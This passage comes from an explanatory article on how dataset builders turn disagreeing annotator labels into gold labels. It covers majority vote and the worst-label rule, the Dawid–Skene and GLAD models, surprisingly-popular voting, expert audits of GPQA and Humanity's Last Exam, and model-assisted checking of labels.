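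These figures probably exaggerate how much majority vote erased. A rule that picks the least popular label tends to pick rare types, even when an annotator chose one by mistake. The differences are also smaller in the paper's test data. Condescending explanations, for example, make up 4.1% of labels there under the minority rule and 3.3% under majority vote, compared with 4.6% and 0.9% in the main analysis.

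To estimate how many minority labels were mistakes, an expert examined 100 disputed posts from each dataset. The expert counted a disagreement as valid if the minority label could reasonably be justified, as it could in 69% of the Twitter disagreements and 76% of those in EDOS. But a label can be defensible without being the best one, and most of the valid disagreements in EDOS arose because several types suited the post and annotators chose different ones. On the simpler question of whether a post was sexist at all, the published figures imply that the EDOS experts agreed with the outvoted annotator in at most about 18% of disputes.

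Models trained on the minority labels exaggerated the difference. Two language models labelled 43% and 49% of the Twitter posts sexist, although only 34% of the minority labels were "sexist". Pandya and colleagues conclude that the rule for choosing gold labels should depend on their purpose. A streaming channel that tolerates no sexism might want a stricter rule than a large social network.

### One dataset under several thresholds

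Some dataset builders publish labels under more than one rule. In *GermEval2024 Shared Task*, Gross, Petrak and colleagues (2024) released 7,984 comments from an Austrian newspaper's forum. Between three and ten annotators scored each comment from 0 (not sexist) to 4 (extremely sexist). Separate official labels show whether at least one annotator, a majority or all of them gave a score above 0. Because the number of annotators varies, some comments have more chances than others to be labelled sexist under the "at least one" rule.

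Woodrow and Mieskes (2025), in *Detecting Sexism and Its Severity in German Online Comments*, apply the rules to a comment that asks, "What's with the dumb little star?" It mocks the asterisk that some German writers use to make nouns gender-inclusive. Four annotators scored it 0 (not sexist), three scored it 1 and three scored it 2. The comment is sexist under the "at least one" and majority rules, but not under the rule that requires everyone to agree. Yet the most common score is 0, so using that score as the gold label would mark the comment as not sexist.

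The annotators answered two kinds of question. The first was whether a comment is sexist under the newspaper's guidelines, which count denying that men and women are paid differently as sexist. A comment can therefore have a true label under the guidelines even if an annotator disagrees with them. The second was how severe the comment is, scored by how uncomfortable it makes the annotator feel, and annotators can legitimately differ on that.

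Two recent datasets show how much the threshold matters. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether its comments were sexist. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) tested language models on questions related to disability. Two of four annotators judged whether each of 525 responses was harmful, and a fifth person settled the 143 disagreements. The table also includes the Twitter posts from the sexism study.

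| Dataset | Annotators per item | Harmful or sexist according to any annotator | According to the majority | According to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bazaid and Zubiaga | 3 | 58% | 42% | 24% |
| Pandya and colleagues, Twitter posts | 5 | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| Kim and colleagues | 2 | 40% | 24% (after adjudication) | 13% |

### Should one objection be enough?

One argument for the worst-label rule is that unnoticed harm can be worse than an unnecessary warning. Another is that the people most affected may be a small minority of the annotators. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, calls majority vote a primary site of demographic discrimination because it treats minority views as noise.

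Experience also makes some harms easier to recognise. In one DisaBench prompt, a user who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong. A complete list may look helpful to an annotator who has never had agoraphobia, but it can feed the user's fear. The adjudicator who settled the disagreements had experience testing AI systems for failures, but not living with a disability. Kim and colleagues report that the adjudicator flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the type of harm. So although the adjudicator judged 86 of the 143 disputed responses safe, some of the objections to them may have been sound.

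*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators who answered more consistently tended to rate content as more harmful, so strict annotators are not necessarily careless.

The main argument against the worst-label rule is that it flags too much. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that GPT-5.6 Terra too often labelled religious advice on modesty and neutral debate about gender roles as sexist. If one annotator in three had objected to such a comment, the model's answer would be correct under the rule. A benchmark that uses the rule can therefore reward models for over-flagging, and a moderation system trained on its labels may remove legitimate religious or political speech.

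The standard also depends heavily on who is on the panel. The three annotators of the Moroccan comments each called between 33% and 55% of them sexist. Under the worst-label rule, 63% would be labeled sexist, and the strictest annotator flagged 88% of those. Replacing that one person could change a large share of the gold labels.

*Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compares how well different groups of reviewers would protect people from comments those people find toxic. Under a majority vote of five, women's protection was 5.0 percentage points lower when reviewers came from a pool that resembled Reddit's users instead of the general population. When any one of the five could remove a comment, it was 10.7 points lower. Black people's protection was still 7 to 12 points lower than White people's under that second rule.

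A single objection can protect a group only if someone on the panel objects. If the 20% who object in the earlier example all belong to one group, a random panel of three will include none of them about half the time. A builder who wants that group's judgement has to recruit its members, whichever labelling rule the builder uses.

### How can a builder tell missing knowledge from different values?

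The simplest way to tell whether annotators disagree about values or facts is to ask for their reasons. Muhumuza and colleagues studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. They looked at posts where the workers were split between "hate speech" and "offensive". In 58% of the pairs of workers who chose different labels, more than half of the highlighted words were the same, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that these workers noticed the same evidence but disagreed about what counts as hate speech. It doesn't prove that both understood the evidence, since one worker might not have known that a phrase was a coded insult. A written explanation would be more likely to reveal that.

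Annotators' reasons can also show that the definition is unclear. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) traces every disagreement between two raters on one safety check for mental-health chatbots to two questions of definition, which a clinician later settled in writing. In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), annotators discussed whether the word "any" made the criticism "The authors lack any clear discussion" toxic, and agreed on a rule for such words. A rule like this gives later items a true label under the dataset's definition, although another team could reasonably have chosen a different rule.

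The builder can then supply the missing information and ask for the label again. In the pizza example, this means showing annotators the solution that uses the iron. Those who change their label to "inefficient" probably just hadn't thought of it. For the comment about the little star, the builder could explain what the asterisk means. An annotator who understands the explanation but still sees no sexism probably has a different view of what sexism is.

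Annotators should not see how the others voted, because they might change their labels just to fit in. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes a version of this test with model judges, which reconsider a disputed image after reading each other's reasons. If they still disagree, three stronger models decide by majority vote. This produces a usable label, but if the remaining dispute is about values, there is no true label for the second vote to match either. The project also keeps the vote distributions, so users can see which decisions were split.

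Comparing groups of annotators can show whether disagreement follows a pattern. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. In simulated panels of five, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 images in the "bias" category that panels of everyone else would probably have passed.

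Such a pattern is unlikely to come from carelessness, but it could come from values or knowledge. Some raters may recognise a stereotype that others have never encountered, so the builder should explain it to the others and ask again. Group membership is also only a rough guide to an individual's opinion. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score for personal harm than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

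Clear-cut test items help to rule out carelessness and misunderstood instructions. Bazaid and Zubiaga's nine annotators each labelled at least 95% of such items correctly, and they gave repeated comments the same label 93% of the time on average. Yet the share of comments they called sexist ranged from 32% to 55%, and it varied widely even among the three who judged the same Moroccan comments. They probably had different thresholds for sexism, though an annotator who labels easy items correctly may still lack the knowledge to judge harder ones.

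If annotators still disagree after seeing the same information, the builder can publish the distribution of labels and describe the annotators. If the benchmark needs a single label, the builder can state exactly what that label means, for example that at least one of three Moroccan annotators found the comment sexist.

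## What can a builder do instead of counting votes?

Majority vote and the worst-label rule give every annotator's vote the same weight. A builder can instead estimate how reliable each annotator is, ask annotators to predict one another's answers, or change the task so they make fewer mistakes. The statistical methods help most when annotators differ a lot in skill and label many items. But these methods cannot correct a mistake that nearly every annotator makes. Correcting one requires new information, such as a better solution or an expert's judgement.

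### How does the Dawid–Skene model work?

The Dawid–Skene model estimates annotators' error rates from their votes alone. Calculating the error rates requires the true labels and vice versa, so the method starts with a guess and alternates between estimating the two.

1. Guess each item's true label, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the prevalence and each annotator's miss and false-alarm rates.
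3. Use those figures to calculate the probability that each item deserves the unfavourable label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, until the figures stop changing. An item with a 15% probability of being inefficient counts as 0.15 of an inefficient item and 0.85 of an efficient one.

Suppose three annotators with the running example's error rates judge 1,000 solutions, half of which are inefficient. The table shows how they would vote on average and the probability the model would assign to "inefficient".

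| Votes for "inefficient" | Solutions | First guess | Probability after one round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 491 | Efficient | 1% | 13% |
| 1 of 3 | 255 | Efficient | 15% | 73% |
| 2 of 3 | 191 | Inefficient | 81% | 98% |
| 3 of 3 | 63 | Inefficient | 99% | Over 99% |

Under the first guess, 254 solutions are inefficient. The annotators cast 762 votes on these, 571 of them for "inefficient", so the estimated miss rate is 25%. They cast 2,238 votes on the other 746 solutions, 255 of them for "inefficient", so the estimated false-alarm rate is 11%. The three annotators have the same rates here, but a builder would normally calculate each person's separately. The builder can then use these rates to calculate the odds that a lone objector is right.

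Odds = (254 / 746) × (0.75 / 0.11) × (0.25 / 0.89)² ≈ 0.18, or a probability of 15%

The first round gives lone objections too little weight because it starts from the majority's labels, which count them all as false alarms. Its estimated miss rate of 25% implies that about 108 solutions would have three objections, but only 63 do. Later rounds reduce this mismatch until the estimates settle close to the true values of 50% for the miss rate, 5% for the false-alarm rate and 50% for prevalence. The 255 solutions with a lone objector then get the label "inefficient", as they would under the worst-label rule.

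The reason is easier to see if each vote has a weight equal to the natural logarithm of the number by which it multiplies the odds. In the running example, an "inefficient" vote multiplies the odds by 10 and an "efficient" vote by 0.526, so their weights are about +2.3 and −0.64. One objection and two approvals add up to about +1.0, so the objector's label wins if the initial odds are even. At a prevalence of 10%, the initial odds add −2.2, which lowers the total to about −1.2, and the majority's label wins. The model can therefore produce the same label as either rule, depending on the data.

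It can also accept a lone objection from some annotators and not from others, which no single threshold on the number of votes can do. Suppose one of the three has a false-alarm rate of 0.2 instead of 0.05. At even odds, a lone objection from that person totals about −0.4 and is overruled, while one from either colleague totals about +1.2 and decides the label.

### Why shared errors mislead the model

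The calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, and a builder with only three annotators has little chance of testing that. Three annotators choosing between two labels can produce eight combinations of votes. The shares of those combinations add up to one, so only seven of them are independent. The model also has seven unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each annotator. It can therefore often fit the votes perfectly even when the assumption is false.

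If all three annotators miss the same half of the inefficient solutions but raise false alarms independently, then of 1,000 solutions, about 250 receive three objections and 679 receive none. The model would estimate that annotators miss fewer than 1% of inefficient solutions and that only 25% of the solutions are inefficient. It would label the 250 inefficient solutions that everyone missed as "efficient" with almost complete confidence.

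Model judges often share errors, and the Dawid–Skene model did little to improve accuracy for Kohli's panel of nine. On one set of sentence pairs, the model was right 70.7% of the time, against 72.0% for majority vote. On a set with a different task, it was right 89.5% of the time, against 88.7%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes shared errors to similar training data, architectures and prompts, and proposes estimating the dependence between judges directly. That can stop a builder from counting the same evidence several times, but it cannot reveal an error that every judge makes.

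### Does it help to model how hard each item is?

The Dawid–Skene model treats all inefficient solutions as equally easy to identify as inefficient. GLAD, a 2009 model, estimates each annotator's ability and how easy each item is to label.

Probability of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease))

In GLAD, an annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, and 55% of the time on one with an ease of 0.1. An annotator with positive ability never has less than a 50% chance of being right, however hard the item. GLAD therefore cannot describe a problem like the hotel pizza, which most capable annotators may get wrong. Its basic version also gives each annotator a single ability, so it does not separate misses from false alarms.

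In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018), Paun, Carpenter and colleagues compared majority vote with six models on four crowdsourced language datasets and found that differences between annotators mattered more than the difficulty of the items. One model treated all annotators as equally able, and another considered only item difficulty. The other four, including Dawid–Skene and MACE, estimated each annotator's reliability. MACE does this by estimating how often an annotator answers without looking at the item.

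| Dataset | Items | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | MACE | Difficulty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | 177 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Order of events | 462 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 90% | 92% | 93% | 89% |
| What phrases refer to | 5,892 | 88% | 94% | 93% | – |

The largest gain was on labels from an online game, where a few skilled players supplied most of the labels and many weaker players supplied the rest. Some players chose the same common label almost every time. The Dawid–Skene model gives such votes almost no weight, because they are equally likely whatever the true label is. On the word meanings, every annotator was over 95% accurate, so a model had almost nothing to correct.

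Three of the four datasets had at least ten labels per item and the fourth typically had seven, but MacGyver had only three. With so few labels, a builder could use a hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene, which pulls each annotator's estimated error rates towards the group's average. It did as well as any model on the three smaller datasets but reached only 89% on the game, probably because the game's players did not form a single group with a meaningful average.

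### Newer tests of aggregation models

When many annotators are poor, the choice of model can matter a lot. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024), Mechanical Turk workers sorted 3,177 sentence fragments from biomedical abstracts into five categories, with 20 labels per fragment on each of two interfaces. Most workers agreed with a biomedical expert only 20–30% of the time. These are the results for the more advanced interface.

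| Method | All workers | Without workers who failed quality checks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44% | 49% |
| Dawid–Skene | 56% | 64% |
| Dawid–Skene with one overall accuracy per worker | 52% | 82% |

The simplest model benefited most from removing bad workers. But with the other interface it reached only 67%, and another of the eight algorithms did worse than majority vote. A builder without the expert's labels would not have known which result to trust.

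Dawid–Skene also works poorly on small datasets. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) compared the combined scores of 30 random panels of five model judges with human ratings. With 50 items, Dawid–Skene scores followed the human ratings less closely than a plain average did on all three benchmarks. With 200 items, they followed them slightly more closely on two of the three. For a judge using a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene has to estimate an error table with 25 entries, and 50 items are too few to do that reliably. Ahn's alternative estimates only five numbers per judge. It matched or beat the average at every dataset size, though often by a tiny margin. On one benchmark with 50 items, its correlation with human ratings was 0.718, against 0.715 for the average.

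Plain majority vote can also be good enough when the judges are accurate and the categories are clear. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) had 11 language models classify texts by majority vote and reached F1 scores of up to 0.987. Paun and colleagues found no dataset on which majority vote was more accurate than Dawid–Skene, although the 2026 paper cites them as evidence that majority vote beats more complex models on panels like the one it used.

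A few trusted labels can help more than a more elaborate model. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that a small set of them was usually more useful for correcting all the judges' errors than for picking the most accurate judges. Jain and colleagues followed the same principle when they used a regression to correct their judges' leniency.

### Asking annotators to predict one another's answers

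Prelec and colleagues proposed a method, called "surprisingly popular", that can overturn the majority without estimating anyone's error rates. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The winner is the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their question about whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania shows how this works. In a version of the example from *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), 60% of people wrongly answer yes and expect 90% of the others to agree. The 40% who answer no expect 60% to say yes, because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction is therefore 78% for yes and 22% for no. The method chooses "no" because it receives 40% of the votes, more than the 22% predicted.

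The method might suit MacGyver because a person who thinks of ironing the pizza probably realises that few others will. But it needs a large panel. With three annotators, one vote is 33%, so a single vote for "inefficient" wins whenever the annotators predict, on average, that a smaller share will choose that label. A panel that small would usually give the same result as the worst-label rule, including its false alarms.

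Across 490 questions about subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general-knowledge questions on Mechanical Turk. On most of those general-knowledge questions, the workers' average prediction was close to an even split, so the method had little chance to change the result. The method depends on some people knowing the answer and recognising that others don't. A dishonest annotator can also promote an answer by predicting that few people will choose it.

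Later results were mixed. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked people to predict sports results and US elections. Among all students who predicted American football games, the method was right 51.4% of the time and majority vote 53.9%. Among those who scored highest on a football quiz, the figures were 60.2% and 59.0%. For elections, the method did better than majority vote among people who had scored well on a political quiz, but worse among those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. Most of these differences are only a few games or races, and forecasting is harder than labelling because nobody yet knows the answer. Still, the results suggest testing annotators' knowledge instead of asking them to rate it.

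### Giving annotators a better solution, or asking for one

A builder can reduce misses directly by showing annotators a strong reference solution, so that they compare two solutions instead of imagining every alternative. If this lowered the miss rate in the running example from 0.5 to 0.2, majority vote's error rate at even odds would fall from 25.4% to about 5.6%. The worst-label rule would have an error rate of 7.5%, so the builder would no longer have a reason to use it.

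Annotators who all see the same reference may make the same mistakes. They may all overlook a shorter solution, or fault a good one if the reference doesn't work. MacGyver's gold answers would be useful but imperfect references, because they aren't necessarily the most efficient solutions.

Alternatively, the builder can require anyone who votes "inefficient" to write down the better solution, and have someone else check it. This mainly reduces false alarms. Suppose it lowers the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.01, but the extra work discourages some valid objections and raises the miss rate to 0.55. At a prevalence of 50%, the worst-label rule would then get 9.8% of labels wrong instead of 13.4%. At a prevalence of 10%, it would get 4.3% wrong, compared with 5.7% for majority vote at the original rates.

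Writing out an answer can expose a mistake. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes mathematics questions whose writers had to supply full solutions, which in several cases led them to correct their original answers. Similarly, an annotator who tries to describe a shorter way to get cookies out of a jar may notice that the tongs don't reach.

### Expert validation in GPQA

For some items, no amount of prompting will help an annotator who lacks the necessary training. GPQA is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists who had or were pursuing PhDs. Guessing would give a score of 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields were right 34% of the time, after spending more than 30 minutes per question on average with access to the web.

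The experts chose the author's answer 65% of the time. In about a quarter of the other cases, they later recognised that they had made a mistake, and counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The remaining 26% may include both flawed questions and mistakes the experts never noticed, so it is an upper estimate of the share of flawed questions, provided that experts seldom agree with a wrong answer.

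The best-known subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions. For a question to be included, both experts normally had to agree with its author, though one could disagree if that expert had made a clear mistake. Most of the non-experts had to answer it incorrectly. The expert requirement resembles MacGyver's rule for gold answers, in which one objection was enough to reject a draft. The non-expert requirement selects hard questions, and it means that a vote among non-experts would seldom have found the right answer.

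GPQA Diamond seems to have few wrong answers left. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), new experts reviewed its 198 questions and marked seven as unreliable because they disagreed with the authors. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45%, which means the model answered nine questions differently from the key. The key could contain more than nine wrong answers only if the model reproduced some of them, for example because it had seen them in training.

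### Do experts eliminate errors?

Experts also wrote Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions, but it contained many flaws. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined reviews by outside experts, repeated attempts by language models and a final decision by their own experts. They accepted only 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had a correct answer but a faulty explanation, so fewer answers were wrong than these numbers might suggest. After the revisions, eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong.

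In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark's physics questions and found even more serious problems. They had physicists review questions in their own subfields. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at 98 of the 202 questions, and the physicists found flaws in 86 of those. Some had the wrong reference answer, and others left out a necessary assumption. Removing the flawed questions raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. In a smaller benchmark on condensed matter physics, also written by experts, 30 of the 50 questions needed repair or removal.

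A specialist can overlook an unstated assumption because it seems obvious, and hiring more specialists with the same habits may not help. A builder can measure how often experts make mistakes by hiding items with known answers among the real ones. In *DeepFact* (2026), a quarter of the claims that experts checked had known answers, and many of these were made by planting an error in a real sentence. The researchers later told the experts which claims were test items and asked them to confirm the answers, so that a mistake in the answer key would not count against them.

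### Adjudicating only the disagreements

A builder can use an expert's time more efficiently by having the expert judge only the items on which annotators disagree. In the earlier table of 1,000 solutions, 446 had a split vote. If the expert judged all of these correctly, about 63 wrong labels would remain, compared with 134 under the worst-label rule and 254 under majority vote. Nearly all of the 63 would be on inefficient solutions that all three annotators had approved.

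Adjudicating only the 255 solutions with a lone objector is even better, since two objectors are almost always right in this example. A perfect adjudicator would then leave about 66 wrong labels. One who missed 20% of the inefficient solutions and wrongly faulted 2% of the efficient ones would leave about 105. Having that same adjudicator review all 446 splits would leave about 139, because the adjudicator would overturn many correct decisions by two objectors. These figures assume that the adjudicator's mistakes are independent of the annotators'.

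The Dawid–Skene model can make this selection more precise. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes ranking items by their risk of error, using the model's uncertainty about each label. Two items with the same vote split can then have different priorities, depending on who objected. Items on which everyone made the same mistake would still rank near the bottom.

*HEART-Bench* (2026) describes an audit of 176 questions about what a fictional character would do. Three experts answered each question without seeing the key. A fourth reviewed the 19 questions on which one of the three disagreed with the key, and upheld the key every time. This suggests that the lone dissenters were wrong and that rejecting questions after one objection would have discarded 19 good ones. But the fourth expert knew the key's answers and may have been inclined to defend them.

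A builder can also use early disagreements to train reviewers. In *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), pairs of experts checked 150 questions on public health and discussed every disagreement as a group. The same experts then checked another 650 questions, with one reviewer per question. This took 950 reviews instead of the 1,600 needed to check every question twice. The approach depends on the first 150 questions covering most of the difficulties that arise later.

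### Can language models find the wrong labels?

Models can find some of the errors that adjudication misses, because they can check items on which all the annotators agreed. In the physics audit, 88% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions selected because a strong model repeatedly failed them were flawed. But this method can miss many flawed questions. On the condensed matter benchmark, Ansari and colleagues also reviewed questions on which the model had matched the gold answer at least once, and they repaired or removed 30 questions in total. The model had failed every attempt at only 14 questions, so checking only those would have missed at least 16 of the 30. The method also favours the model used to select questions, because it never removes a question on which that model matched a wrong gold answer.

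*BioEVAL* (2026) describes a broader search in a bioengineering benchmark of 380 questions. Its reviewers examined the 20 questions that the fewest of 21 models answered correctly and 20 that all 21 answered correctly. They marked 2 of these 40 for removal and 19 for revision. The reviewers belonged to the consortium that wrote the questions, so outsiders might have found more.

A builder can also look for wrong labels by comparing strong and weak models. If strong models agree on an answer that differs from the gold label while weak models guess almost at random, the gold label may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used this kind of pattern to flag 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions. But GPQA's wrong answers are designed to look plausible, so the strong models may have all chosen the same wrong answer. Only an expert could tell whether each flagged label is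 wrong.

A model's disagreement with a gold label is best treated as a reason to recheck the label. OpenAI used its agents this way when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, and left the final decision to a researcher. If builders automatically replaced every gold label that models disagreed with, mistakes the models share would become gold labels.

### What each option costs

Labelling costs vary widely. GPQA cost about $120,000, and each question took roughly two hours of paid work at close to $100 an hour. He et al. paid 40 crowd workers a total of $16.94 per abstract, or less than three cents per label. GPT-4 labelled each abstract ten times for $0.61 and agreed with the expert 83.6% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the best combination of the workers' votes. Adding GPT-4's labels to the workers' raised the best result to 87.5%, but only 2 of the 16 combinations they tried beat GPT-4 alone.

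| Option | What the builder pays for | When it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | Enough labels from each annotator to estimate error rates | Annotators share errors, or there are few items |
| GLAD | Enough labels on each item to estimate its difficulty | Most capable annotators get the item wrong |
| Surprisingly popular | A large panel and a prediction from every annotator | Those who know the answer don't realise that others don't |
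| Reference solution | One strong solution per problem | A better solution exists, or the reference doesn't work |
| Naming the better solution | Writing and checking every objection | Annotators approve solutions to avoid the extra work |
| Expert annotators | Specialists' time on every item | Experts share assumptions or work outside their subfield |
| Adjudicating lone objections | Expert review of about a quarter of items in the running example at even odds | All the annotators approved a bad item |
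| Model-assisted checking | Computing and expert review of flagged items | The models make the annotators' mistakes or have memorised the key |
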